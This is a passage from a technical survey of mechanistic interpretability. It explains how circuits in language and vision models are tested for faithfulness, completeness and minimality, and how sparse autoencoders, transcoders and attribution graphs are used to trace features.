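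Swapping one word for another can also affect whether the model succeeds at the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 sentences of the Mary and John type with eight different objects. The model failed on 93.3 per cent of the sentences in which someone gave "the keys", and on 7.5 per cent of the others. The test counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, whereas a logit difference compares only the two names. A sentence can therefore fail the test even when its logit difference clearly favours the right name, so a circuit search that used the logit difference might miss the problem.

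## Testing what a circuit is sufficient for

A circuit is sufficient if its score on a task comes close to the full model's on a given set of inputs, with everything outside the circuit ablated in a given way. For the indirect object circuit, the inputs are the Mary and John sentences, the score is the logit difference, and the other attention heads are mean-ablated. The same circuit can pass with one choice of inputs, score and ablation method and fail with another.

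Even with all of them fixed, a matching score is weak evidence that the circuit contains everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their circuit against three criteria that many later papers use in some form.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(C) be the average score on the task when the model runs with everything outside the circuit C ablated, and let F(M) be the full model's average score. The circuit is faithful if this gap is small:

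|F(M) − F(C)|

Benchmarks such as MIB report a ratio instead, so that 1 is perfect. Here a perfect circuit has a gap of 0.

A toy example shows why faithfulness is not enough. Suppose a model contains two identical parallel chains of nodes, C₁ and C₂, and gives the right answer if either chain works (a logical OR). If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, C₁ alone scores 1, the same as the full model. C₁ is therefore perfectly faithful, even though it is only half of what the model runs.

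Completeness catches the omission. For every set K of nodes in the circuit, removing K should affect the circuit and the model alike, so this incompleteness score should be small (the backslash means "without"):

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

If the circuit is C₁ and K is all of it, removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, which scores 0, but the model still has C₂ and scores 1. The incompleteness score is then 1, the worst possible. If the circuit contains both chains, the incompleteness score is 0 for every K.

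Minimality is the opposite check, for parts that don't belong. For every node v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other nodes in the circuit that makes this difference large:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

The set K is needed because a circuit can contain redundant parts. In a circuit with both chains, removing one node of C₁ does not change the score, since C₂ still gives the right answer. But if C₂ has already been removed, removing the same node lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the node does belong in the circuit.

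### How the indirect object circuit scores

The 26 heads produce an average logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so they keep 87 per cent of it. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running, so the heads are sufficient only with those blocks in place.

An unexpected result during the search showed the need for a completeness test. Because most classes of head had several members, Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output. When they removed all the name movers they had found, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, far less than expected. Path patching on the damaged model then revealed other heads that had taken over the copying, and they called the eight with the largest direct effect backup name movers.

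When the model is intact, four of these eight heads behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy them, one attends more to the first "John", and one seems to copy the subject of the clause. Wang and colleagues suspect that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them, but they did not test this. Because of the redundancy, the small effect of removing the name movers badly understates how much the intact model relies on them.

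A simpler circuit has the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, and the induction, duplicate token and previous token heads, but no backup or negative name movers. Its gap to the full model is only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. Someone judging by faithfulness alone would therefore choose the simpler circuit and miss the backup heads.

Tests of completeness partly distinguish the two circuits. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. When they removed random sets of heads or a whole class at a time, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model, while the simpler one did much worse than the model. They then built sets greedily, adding one node at a time to make the incompleteness score as large as possible, and both circuits failed on these sets. The 26-head circuit's score reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original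 logit difference, so the circuit and the model can perform very differently after some removals. Most of the greedy sets mixed heads from several classes, and they could not interpret them.

The circuit does pass the minimality test. For each head, there was a set K of other heads in the circuit such that, once K was removed, removing the head as well changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value. For most heads, K was the rest of the head's class, but some needed a more careful choice.

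### How much depends on the ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that scores vary with the ablation, and argues that the ablation is part of the task. With zero ablation, a circuit for the Mary and John sentences has to include whatever makes the model predict a name at all. Mean ablation preserves that tendency, so the circuit only has to include what selects the right name. Neither ablation is wrong, but a set of prompts has no best circuit until the evaluation method is fixed. This also weakens comparisons between circuits found by automatic search and circuits found by hand, because a low overlap may come from a difference in ablation rather than a failure of the search.

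The choice of ablation can greatly change the size of the circuit found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran ACDC on indirect object identification in GPT-2 with two ablations at the same threshold. The circuits averaged 353 edges when activations on removed edges were replaced with those from comparison inputs, and 2,195 when they were replaced with zeros.

Sufficiency tests also differ in how much they ablate. If a search returns a list of edges, the natural test keeps only those edges and ablates the rest. Many studies use a looser test that keeps every outgoing edge of any node with at least one edge on the list. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared the two tests in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For a core set of edges that the search had selected under every condition, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher under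 the looser test, with the largest gap in the largest model. A nearly perfect score under the looser test may therefore come mostly from edges the search did not select.

### Statistical tests on six circuits

Shi and colleagues replaced judgements of what counts as "close" or "small" with hypothesis tests. They applied three strict ones to six published circuits.

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to have the higher score, to within 10 percentage points.
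- Independence: when the circuit is ablated and the rest of the model runs, the remaining score should carry no statistical information about the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge that is known to be irrelevant. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

Two of the circuits come from the compiled transformers on which Conmy and colleagues had tried ACDC. One reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of a certain token. The remaining four come from trained models.

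| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence reversal (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Token proportion (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python docstrings, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year in a date range, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

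Some of these failures are less serious than they look. The equivalence test ignores the size of a difference, so a circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every input would fail. Shi and colleagues also took their set-up from the ACDC experiments, whereas Wang and colleagues had used averages computed at each token position. This change of method may account for part of the indirect object circuit's result. However, passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss violations.

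In a more lenient comparison, all four circuits from trained models did well. The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30 per cent. The circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, but about 20 per cent of the edges in the indirect object circuit and about half of those in the date circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

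This need not contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that every head in their circuit matters, because the two minimality tests measure different things. Shi and colleagues remove an edge from an otherwise intact circuit, while Wang and colleagues may first remove other heads that could compensate for the one being tested. In the OR example, a circuit with both chains would pass Wang and colleagues' test but fail Shi and colleagues' test. A circuit with backup heads is likely to do the same.

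### A network on which greedy search gets stuck

Redundancy is not the only thing that can defeat a search. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a network with three hidden units and one input x between 0 and 1:

v₁ = ReLU(x), v₂ = ReLU(x), v₃ = x

output = v₁ − v₂ + v₃

The first two units cancel, so the output is x. We call a circuit faithful if it also gives exactly x everywhere on this interval when the removed units are set to zero. The table lists what remains after different sets of units are removed. Its last column adds negative inputs, which are not part of the task.

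| Units kept | Output for x from 0 to 1 | Output for negative x |
|---|---|---|
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | x | x |
| v₂, v₃ | 0 | x |
| v₁, v₃ | 2x | x |
| v₁, v₂ | 0 | 0 |
| v₁ | x | 0 |
| v₃ | x | x |

v₁ is sufficient by itself, and so is v₃. A greedy search that removes one unit at a time can't reach either of them, because it would first have to pass through a pair, and none of the three pairs is sufficient. The search therefore returns the whole network, which makes every unit look essential.

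Hadad and colleagues use such cases to separate several meanings of "minimal". A circuit is locally minimal if no single part can be removed without breaking it, as with the whole network here. It is subset-minimal if no combination of parts can be removed, and cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit in the model has fewer parts. A fourth and weaker kind, quasi-minimality, requires only one part whose removal breaks the circuit. Both v₁ and v₃ are cardinally minimal, the strictest of these definitions, so even a perfect search for the smallest circuit would not single out one of them. Yet they perform different computations. For negative inputs, v₃ still matches the network while v₁ gives zero, but no test on inputs from 0 to 1 can reveal the difference.

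Greedy search fails here because faithfulness is not monotonic, meaning that adding a part to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. The unit v₁ works alone but stops working when v₂ is added. Language models also have parts like v₂, such as negative name movers, which lower the score of any circuit that includes them. Shi and colleagues saw the indirect object circuit's faithfulness go up and down as they removed more edges.

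Hadad and colleagues prove that if faithfulness is monotonic, a single greedy pass ends in a subset-minimal circuit. They also give two conditions that together guarantee monotonicity. First, the circuit must match the model, within a tolerance, on every input in a continuous region and for every set of activations outside the circuit that inputs from that region (or a larger one) can produce. Second, any mixture of activations from different inputs must be one that a single input could have produced. The second condition is hard for a deep network to meet, because the activations in one layer largely determine those in the next.

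To check a whole region of inputs rather than a sample of points, researchers connect the circuit and the model to a shared input and use verification software to test whether their outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other. In tests on small image classifiers and other vision models from four standard datasets, circuits found by ordinary sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the region in only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. Certified circuits did so in every case and were only slightly larger, averaging 19 convolutional filters instead of 16 for the photographs of CIFAR-10. But each certified circuit took about 50 minutes to find, compared with a quarter of a second for sampling, and current verifiers can't handle large transformers, so sufficiency in language models is still established only for the inputs tested.

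### Many circuits for one task

If a network with three units has two smallest circuits, a large model probably has many. Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's criteria lead to a single explanation. They trained small networks on Boolean functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found more than one at every stage. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, several fitted, and a single algorithm could fit different parts of the network.

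Chen and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2, which has too many subgraphs to list. They used gradient descent to learn a mask over the edges, with rewards for doing the task, for using few edges, and for leaving the rest of the model unable to do the task. After finding one circuit, they searched again with an added penalty for reusing its edges. They set the contribution of removed edges to zero, so each circuit had to work without input from the rest of the model.

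For indirect object identification, two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of all the edges that either used, close to what chance would give. On eight other tasks, the overlap between pairs of accurate circuits was 5 to 11 per cent. Twenty searches on the indirect object task produced circuits that averaged 99.6 per cent accuracy, but only 11 edges occurred in all of them. The circuits from 20 searches that differed only in their random starting point shared just 20 edges, so the penalty was not the main cause of the low overlap.

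Other search methods also gave varying results. ACDC returned different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the arbitrary order in which it visited the heads of a layer. EAP's circuits changed with the names in the sentences.

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. If the model is roughly linear near the inputs in question, a circuit's output is the sum of its edges' separate contributions. Tens of thousands of edges can be combined into an astronomical number of subsets, and many very different subsets must have nearly the same sum. If the right answer also wins by some margin, small differences between the sums don't change the prediction. Alternative circuits should therefore exist if the linearity holds, but this doesn't show that the model uses them.

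One reason for caution about how far the experiments go is how circuits were scored. A circuit counted as correct if it ranked the right name above the wrong one by any margin, a much looser standard than matching the logit difference. When Chen and colleagues trained edge pruning to match the model's full output distribution, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 34 per cent, compared with 6 per cent when they trained it on the task alone. They attribute the higher overlap to edges that preserve the rest of the output and have nothing to do with the task. The overlap would also rise if a stricter score left fewer circuits to choose from.

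The other reason is that these circuits don't behave like parallel mechanisms. In the OR example, the model keeps working when it loses one chain because it still has the other. Here, removing the first circuit cut the model's accuracy to 46 per cent, about what guessing between two names would give, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. Either the second circuit needs the 96 edges it shares with the first, or the thousands of edges outside it interfere with it unless they are removed. If they interfere, the search has found a subnetwork that can do the task once it is cut out of the model, which is a weaker finding than a second mechanism at work in normal operation.

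### Whether different circuits share a mechanism

Two different lists of edges can describe the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this possibility on a copying task. The model reads a sequence of unrelated words, then sees part of it again and has to predict the word that came next the first time. The paper keeps this rule fixed and varies how common the words are in the model's training data. ACDC produced 75 circuits, from three repetitions of each of five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed control) in five Pythia models.

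A researcher who compared only the circuits' edges might conclude that the models copy rare and common words in different ways. The circuits for rare words are larger in four of the five models, and circuits from the same band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap is 38.5 per cent within a band and 36.6 per cent between bands.

The functional tests do not support that conclusion. If the edges selected for only one band had a function specific to that band, adding them to the common core should raise accuracy there and have little effect on other bands. In the largest model, adding them raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on their own band. Only 1 to 2 per cent of these edges were selected in all three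 repetitions, so most of them probably reflect noise in the search. The edges that ACDC selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. They include the previous token and induction heads expected in a copying circuit.

A further experiment bypassed the circuits and copied the residual stream at the last token of one sequence into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first sequence's answer at least 94 per cent of the time, and whether the two sequences came from the same band made almost no difference.

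A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one, so the paper includes a positive control in which the mechanisms differ. The control uses ten small transformers trained on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After one cue, the model must copy an answer from the prompt, and after the other it must ignore the prompt and recall the answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of those, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. In these six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 per cent and worked equally well on each other's data. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21 per cent, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

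This is good evidence that edge lists alone can't establish that two circuits use different mechanisms, and a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement supports the same conclusion. It doesn't settle whether the circuits that Chen and colleagues found use different mechanisms. The copying circuits come from ordinary repeated searches, share 37 to 79 per cent of their edges, and contain a recognisable core. The GPT-2 circuits have almost no core and come from a search that rewards any subgraph that gets the answer right. Nobody has yet run the transfer tests on them. The positive control is also an easy case, since the two rules use different kinds of component in a four-layer model. Two mechanisms that compete within the same heads of a large model would be harder to tell apart.

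### Necessity, other inputs and the algorithm

A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary to the model, and necessity is also hard to test. Shi and colleagues found that ablating each of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than ablating random circuits made from the remaining edges. But when they ablated by substituting activations from comparison inputs, ablating either of the GPT-2 circuits did more damage than ablating the entire model. Replacing every activation gives the output for the comparison input, whereas replacing only the circuit's activations can leave behind parts that push towards the wrong answer. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from ablating a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

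Removing parts one at a time can also mislead. Chen and colleagues compared many of their circuits and arrived at one with only three edges, which picks the right name in 86.7 per cent of sentences. The edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Each edge looks unnecessary when tested alone, because deleting any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but deleting any two cut it to about 31 per cent.

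A circuit can also be sufficient on its own task yet reveal little about how the model handles nearby inputs. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, a second mention of the other name should cause errors. They inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives her something. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so added length was not the cause. The correct prediction supports their account, though they admit that someone could have found such sentences without it. But the S-inhibition heads now also attended to the second "Mary", which the original sentences didn't contain, and the circuit analysis doesn't cover that behaviour.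 *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the circuit itself fails systematically on some harmless inputs.

The hardest thing to establish is that the model runs the algorithm researchers attribute to it, as the three-edge circuit shows. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, so in the full model it lowers the score of "Mary". In the three-edge circuit, its queries and keys receive no input, so it cannot favor any position and presumably attends to all of them about equally. If it still lowers the score of every name it attends to, the score of "John" falls twice as much because "John" appears twice, which leaves "Mary" with the higher score. That would solve the task, but it isn't what Wang and colleagues found this head doing in the intact model.

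## Choosing the units: components or features

A circuit search can only return the kinds of units that researchers put into the graph. For the indirect object task, Wang and colleagues used attention heads, so they found a circuit of heads. The same model and sentences would give a different circuit if the nodes were neurons or features. Components (attention heads and MLP blocks) are exact parts of the model, but each does many jobs. Features are easier to name, but researchers have to train a second network to extract them, and it reproduces the first network only in part.

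### What components can isolate

Using components as the units requires no extra training. Their outputs add up to the residual stream, so a researcher who removes one knows exactly what is gone, and together the components cover the whole model. However, a component that matters for one task often matters for others too.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this on six tasks, from addition to school science questions, in five language models. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the highest-scoring 10 per cent of the model's components. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of the examples. They then repeated the procedure with single MLP neurons. Each model has 234 to 1,188 components, but 229,000 to 350,000 neurons.

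The component circuits were consistent across examples but not specific to the task. With EAP-IG scores, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6 per cent of each example's own circuit, but setting it to zero lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than setting another task's circuit to zero. Neuron circuits were more specific, since removing a task's own neurons did far more damage than removing another task's, but they were less consistent. The neurons that recurred across examples covered a median of only 3.9 per cent of each example's circuit.

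MLP blocks account for much of the overlap between tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B they are about 4 per cent of the components but up to 41 per cent of a circuit, and in the two Gemma 2 models the EAP-IG circuits consist almost entirely of them. A block containing thousands of neurons is useful for nearly everything, so we learn little about a task from finding one in its circuit. The search method affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had 56 per cent of their combined components in common, while the circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had only 23 per cent in common.

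Features could in principle avoid both problems, since a feature can be narrower than a block and steadier than a neuron. But Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that feature circuits don't have both properties either, so for now the case for features rests more on how easily people can name them.

### From activations to features

The usual tool for extracting features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to copy a layer's activations. It has many more units than the layer has dimensions, but only a few of them may be active at once. For an activation vector x, a common version computes

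z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder W_enc gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder W_dec adds up one direction for each feature kept, and b is a learned offset. Training minimizes the difference between x and its copy x̂. If it succeeds, a few active features describe what many neurons were doing together.

A small example shows why this method can undo superposition and when it fails. A layer with two neurons stores three features as directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second feature is present, with strength 2, the activation is about (−1, 1.73). An encoder that multiplies this by the same three directions gets scores of −1, 2 and −1. Keeping only the positive score recovers the second feature at strength 2. If the first two features are both present with strength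 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the copy is half the correct size. Like superposition itself, the method relies on such features rarely occurring together.

Barez and colleagues list further faults in real autoencoders: some features never activate, some duplicate others, and some change when training starts from a different random seed.

An autoencoder also describes only one point in the network. The non-linear function inside the MLP block makes it hard to explain how one layer's features produce the next layer's. A transcoder solves this by predicting the block's output instead of reconstructing its input. It turns the block's input into a few active features, and each one adds a fixed direction, multiplied by the feature's activation, to the predicted output.

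Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder. Features at each layer ℓ take their input from the residual stream xˡ there, but they can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one:

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ W_dec^(k→ℓ) aᵏ, summed over layers k = 1, …, ℓ

JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷˡ and the true MLP output yˡ at every layer, plus a penalty for having many active features.

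| Method | Input | What it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one point | The same activations |
| Transcoder | Input to one MLP block | That block's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Residual stream at every layer | Every MLP block's output, from features at that layer and earlier ones |

Cross-layer transcoders shorten explanations. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read but may misrepresent the model. Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in the longer graph, and if the model does this, the shorter graph hides it.

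Anthropic trained these transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. The largest one for the small model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5 per cent. A transcoder for Haiku with 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, still had an error of 21.7 per cent.

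Substituting the reconstructions for all the MLP outputs gives a replacement model, in which errors in early layers affect later ones. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so easy predictions did not raise the figure. A 50 per cent match is impressive for a model built from interpretable parts, but far too low for it to replace the original in general.

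### Joining features into a graph for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt and trace a circuit through the corrected version. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are features, the prompt's tokens, error terms and candidate outputs.

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention weights and the denominators of its normalisation steps, and hold them fixed.
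2. Substitute the transcoder's features for the MLP blocks. At every layer and token position, add an error node equal to whatever the reconstruction missed.
3. Compute an edge from each active feature s to each later active feature t. Its size is aₛwₛₜ, where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ sums the weights along all direct routes through the residual stream and the fixed attention.
4. Score every node by its influence on the output, and prune the weak nodes and edges.
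5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".
6. Test the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

When attention and normalisation are held fixed, everything between two features is linear, so the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold.

For the pruning step, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, then A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

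B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by about 20 per cent. The pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so people then group the features by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to activate features that promote the word "Austin". A shortcut also runs from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

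They then tested the graph in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate step for this sentence. The graph covers one prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues' circuit covers a whole family of sentences.

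Transcoders also offer something closer to the 2020 idea of a circuit. The weight between two features through the residual stream alone is the same on every prompt, so in principle these weights give a general wiring diagram. In practice, many of the largest weights have no effect because they connect features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues got a readable diagram for addition by keeping only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99, but for the most part they found the general connections hard to understand.

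### What an attribution graph is sufficient for

Before pruning, the corrected replacement model is guaranteed to give exactly the same output as the original model on its prompt, because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss. A transcoder with random features would also match the output, even though its features would contribute very little. An attribution graph is therefore sufficient for the output only if it includes the error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

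The share of influence on the output that passes through features is more informative. Ameisen and colleagues compute two scores from the edges. Their "completeness" score, unrelated to Wang and colleagues' criterion of the same name, is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than errors. The stricter "replacement" score counts only influence that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens. For a representative prompt, the scores were 0.80 and 0.61, so almost two-fifths of the influence began at an error node. With an ordinary transcoder at each layer, they were 0.78 and 0.37.

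The simplified diagrams in the case studies explain less than that. They often leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features that detect that a prompt is a maths problem, so Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether the diagrams are sufficient.

A graph can also describe a mechanism that the original model doesn't use. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs did better at ranking influences, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's computed influence on a later feature and the effect of removing the first feature. The experiments on groups of features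 are a coarser check because the researchers usually chose the range of layers with the largest effect and kept attention fixed throughout.

The biggest gap comes from fixing the attention weights. On the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Haiku traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is what an induction head explains. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the option marked B but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right. Kamath and colleagues later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of pairs of interacting features.

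When a request for malicious code was written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on those tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led Haiku to refuse. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though an answer may depend on one feature having suppressed another. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) extended the method beyond the company's own models by releasing a library for models with public weights.

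### Neurons, channels and features in image models

While language researchers began studying edges between components, most vision researchers kept using smaller units. In a convolutional network, the usual unit is the channel, one set of weights applied at every position in the image. The curve detectors are channels. Circuits made of edges between the components of vision transformers came later, and finding them depends on a suitable comparison image.

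Rajaram and colleagues automated the search for visual circuits in 2024. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, credit them with extracting subnetworks that recognise particular concepts, and with showing that edits to these subnetworks could change predictions and make models more robust. For their own circuits, Suhail and colleagues keep the most active channels in each layer for a single picture. They score the edge from channel s to channel d as

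‖W_ds‖₁ · Eₛ

where Eₛ measures how active s is and ‖W_ds‖₁ adds up the absolute weights between the two. This is quick to compute, but it treats an inhibiting connection like an exciting one. In the curve detector circuit, that difference was half of the algorithm. A high score also doesn't show that the prediction would change without the edge.

Circuits built from channels depend heavily on the example pictures used to find them. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address this by running a search on 1,000 random subsets of the pictures for a class, leaving out each picture with probability 0.6. A channel enters the circuit only if the search selects it in more than 95 per cent of the subsets. The method rejects channels that the search leaves out equally often and abstains on the rest, which also stay out of the circuit.

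They prove that, with 99.9 per cent confidence, the decisions to include or exclude a channel would remain the same after up to r additions, deletions or replacements of pictures, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

τ is the required share of votes and p is the probability of leaving out a picture. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the fraction is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one picture. Larger example sets allow stronger guarantees, up to 59 changes. Hadad and colleagues certify something different, namely that a fixed circuit's output stays close to the model's across a range of inputs.

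On 100 ImageNet classes, the certified circuits for the network ResNet-101 recognised 95 per cent of the pictures of their own class, using 34 per cent of the channels. Circuits from the ordinary search recognised 83 per cent using 70 per cent of the channels, and the whole network recognised 78 per cent. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the certified circuits recognised 94 per cent and the whole network 7 per cent.

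These figures should be read with care, because Anani and colleagues test each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. Removing channels that support rival classes raises the score whether or not the remaining channels explain how the network recognises the animal. By Wang and colleagues' faithfulness criterion, the certified circuits also differ from the full network by 17 points, compared with 5 for the ordinary circuits. The stability guarantee still holds, but the accuracy doesn't show that the circuit reproduces the network's computation. The language results avoid part of this problem. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, certification removed 58 per cent of the edges in an EAP-IG circuit, while accuracy stayed at the full model's 100 per cent.

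Vision transformers cut a picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Their neurons tend to mix more meanings than those of convolutional networks, which makes features a more attractive unit. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of three vision transformers: a picture classifier, CLIP (which matches pictures with captions), and DINOv2.

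One method for building a circuit for a picture starts with the features in the last layer that matter most for the predicted class, then moves back a layer at a time, keeping the features with the strongest effect on those already chosen. A picture has hundreds of patches, so a graph with a separate node for every feature at every patch would be too large to read. The method instead averages each feature over all patches and works directly on the residual stream, without following individual attention heads. The resulting circuit is small enough for a person to study, but it doesn't show where in the picture a feature was active or which patch passed information to which.

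They measured faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes on 1,500 ImageNet pictures, with 100 per cent as the best possible score.

| Nodes | Classifier | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Neurons | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Random neurons | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |

Features clearly do better than neurons here, but the search method also matters a great deal. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, and before Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the classifier's neuron circuits scored 26.3, barely above random. The table compares the units under one search method, so a better search might narrow the gap.

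In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) applied Anthropic's method to CLIP. CLIP has one extra token, the class token, whose final state represents the whole picture. They replaced the MLP outputs in all 12 layers with reconstructions, either for the class token alone or for every token. The table shows the percentage of pictures that the version of CLIP with larger patches classified correctly.

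| Pictures | Original model | Class token replaced | All tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.74 | 51.12 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 43.36 | 39.12 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.86 | 68.90 |

Replacing the MLP blocks for the class token alone does not lower accuracy, but this is an easy test because the patches still go through the original blocks and the class token can collect the results through attention. The losses come from replacing the early processing of patches. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced only the last five layers for every token, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 62.08 per cent. In the hardest CIFAR-100 test, ordinary transcoders reached 53.89 per cent, slightly better than cross-layer ones, so that test did not show the advantage that Ameisen and colleagues found for cross-layer transcoders in language models.

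### Comparing circuits in two vision models

Features make it possible to compare circuits in models that share no neurons or heads. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder on activations from several models at once, so that a single list of features described all of them. Their work covered the models' representations but not the steps between layers.

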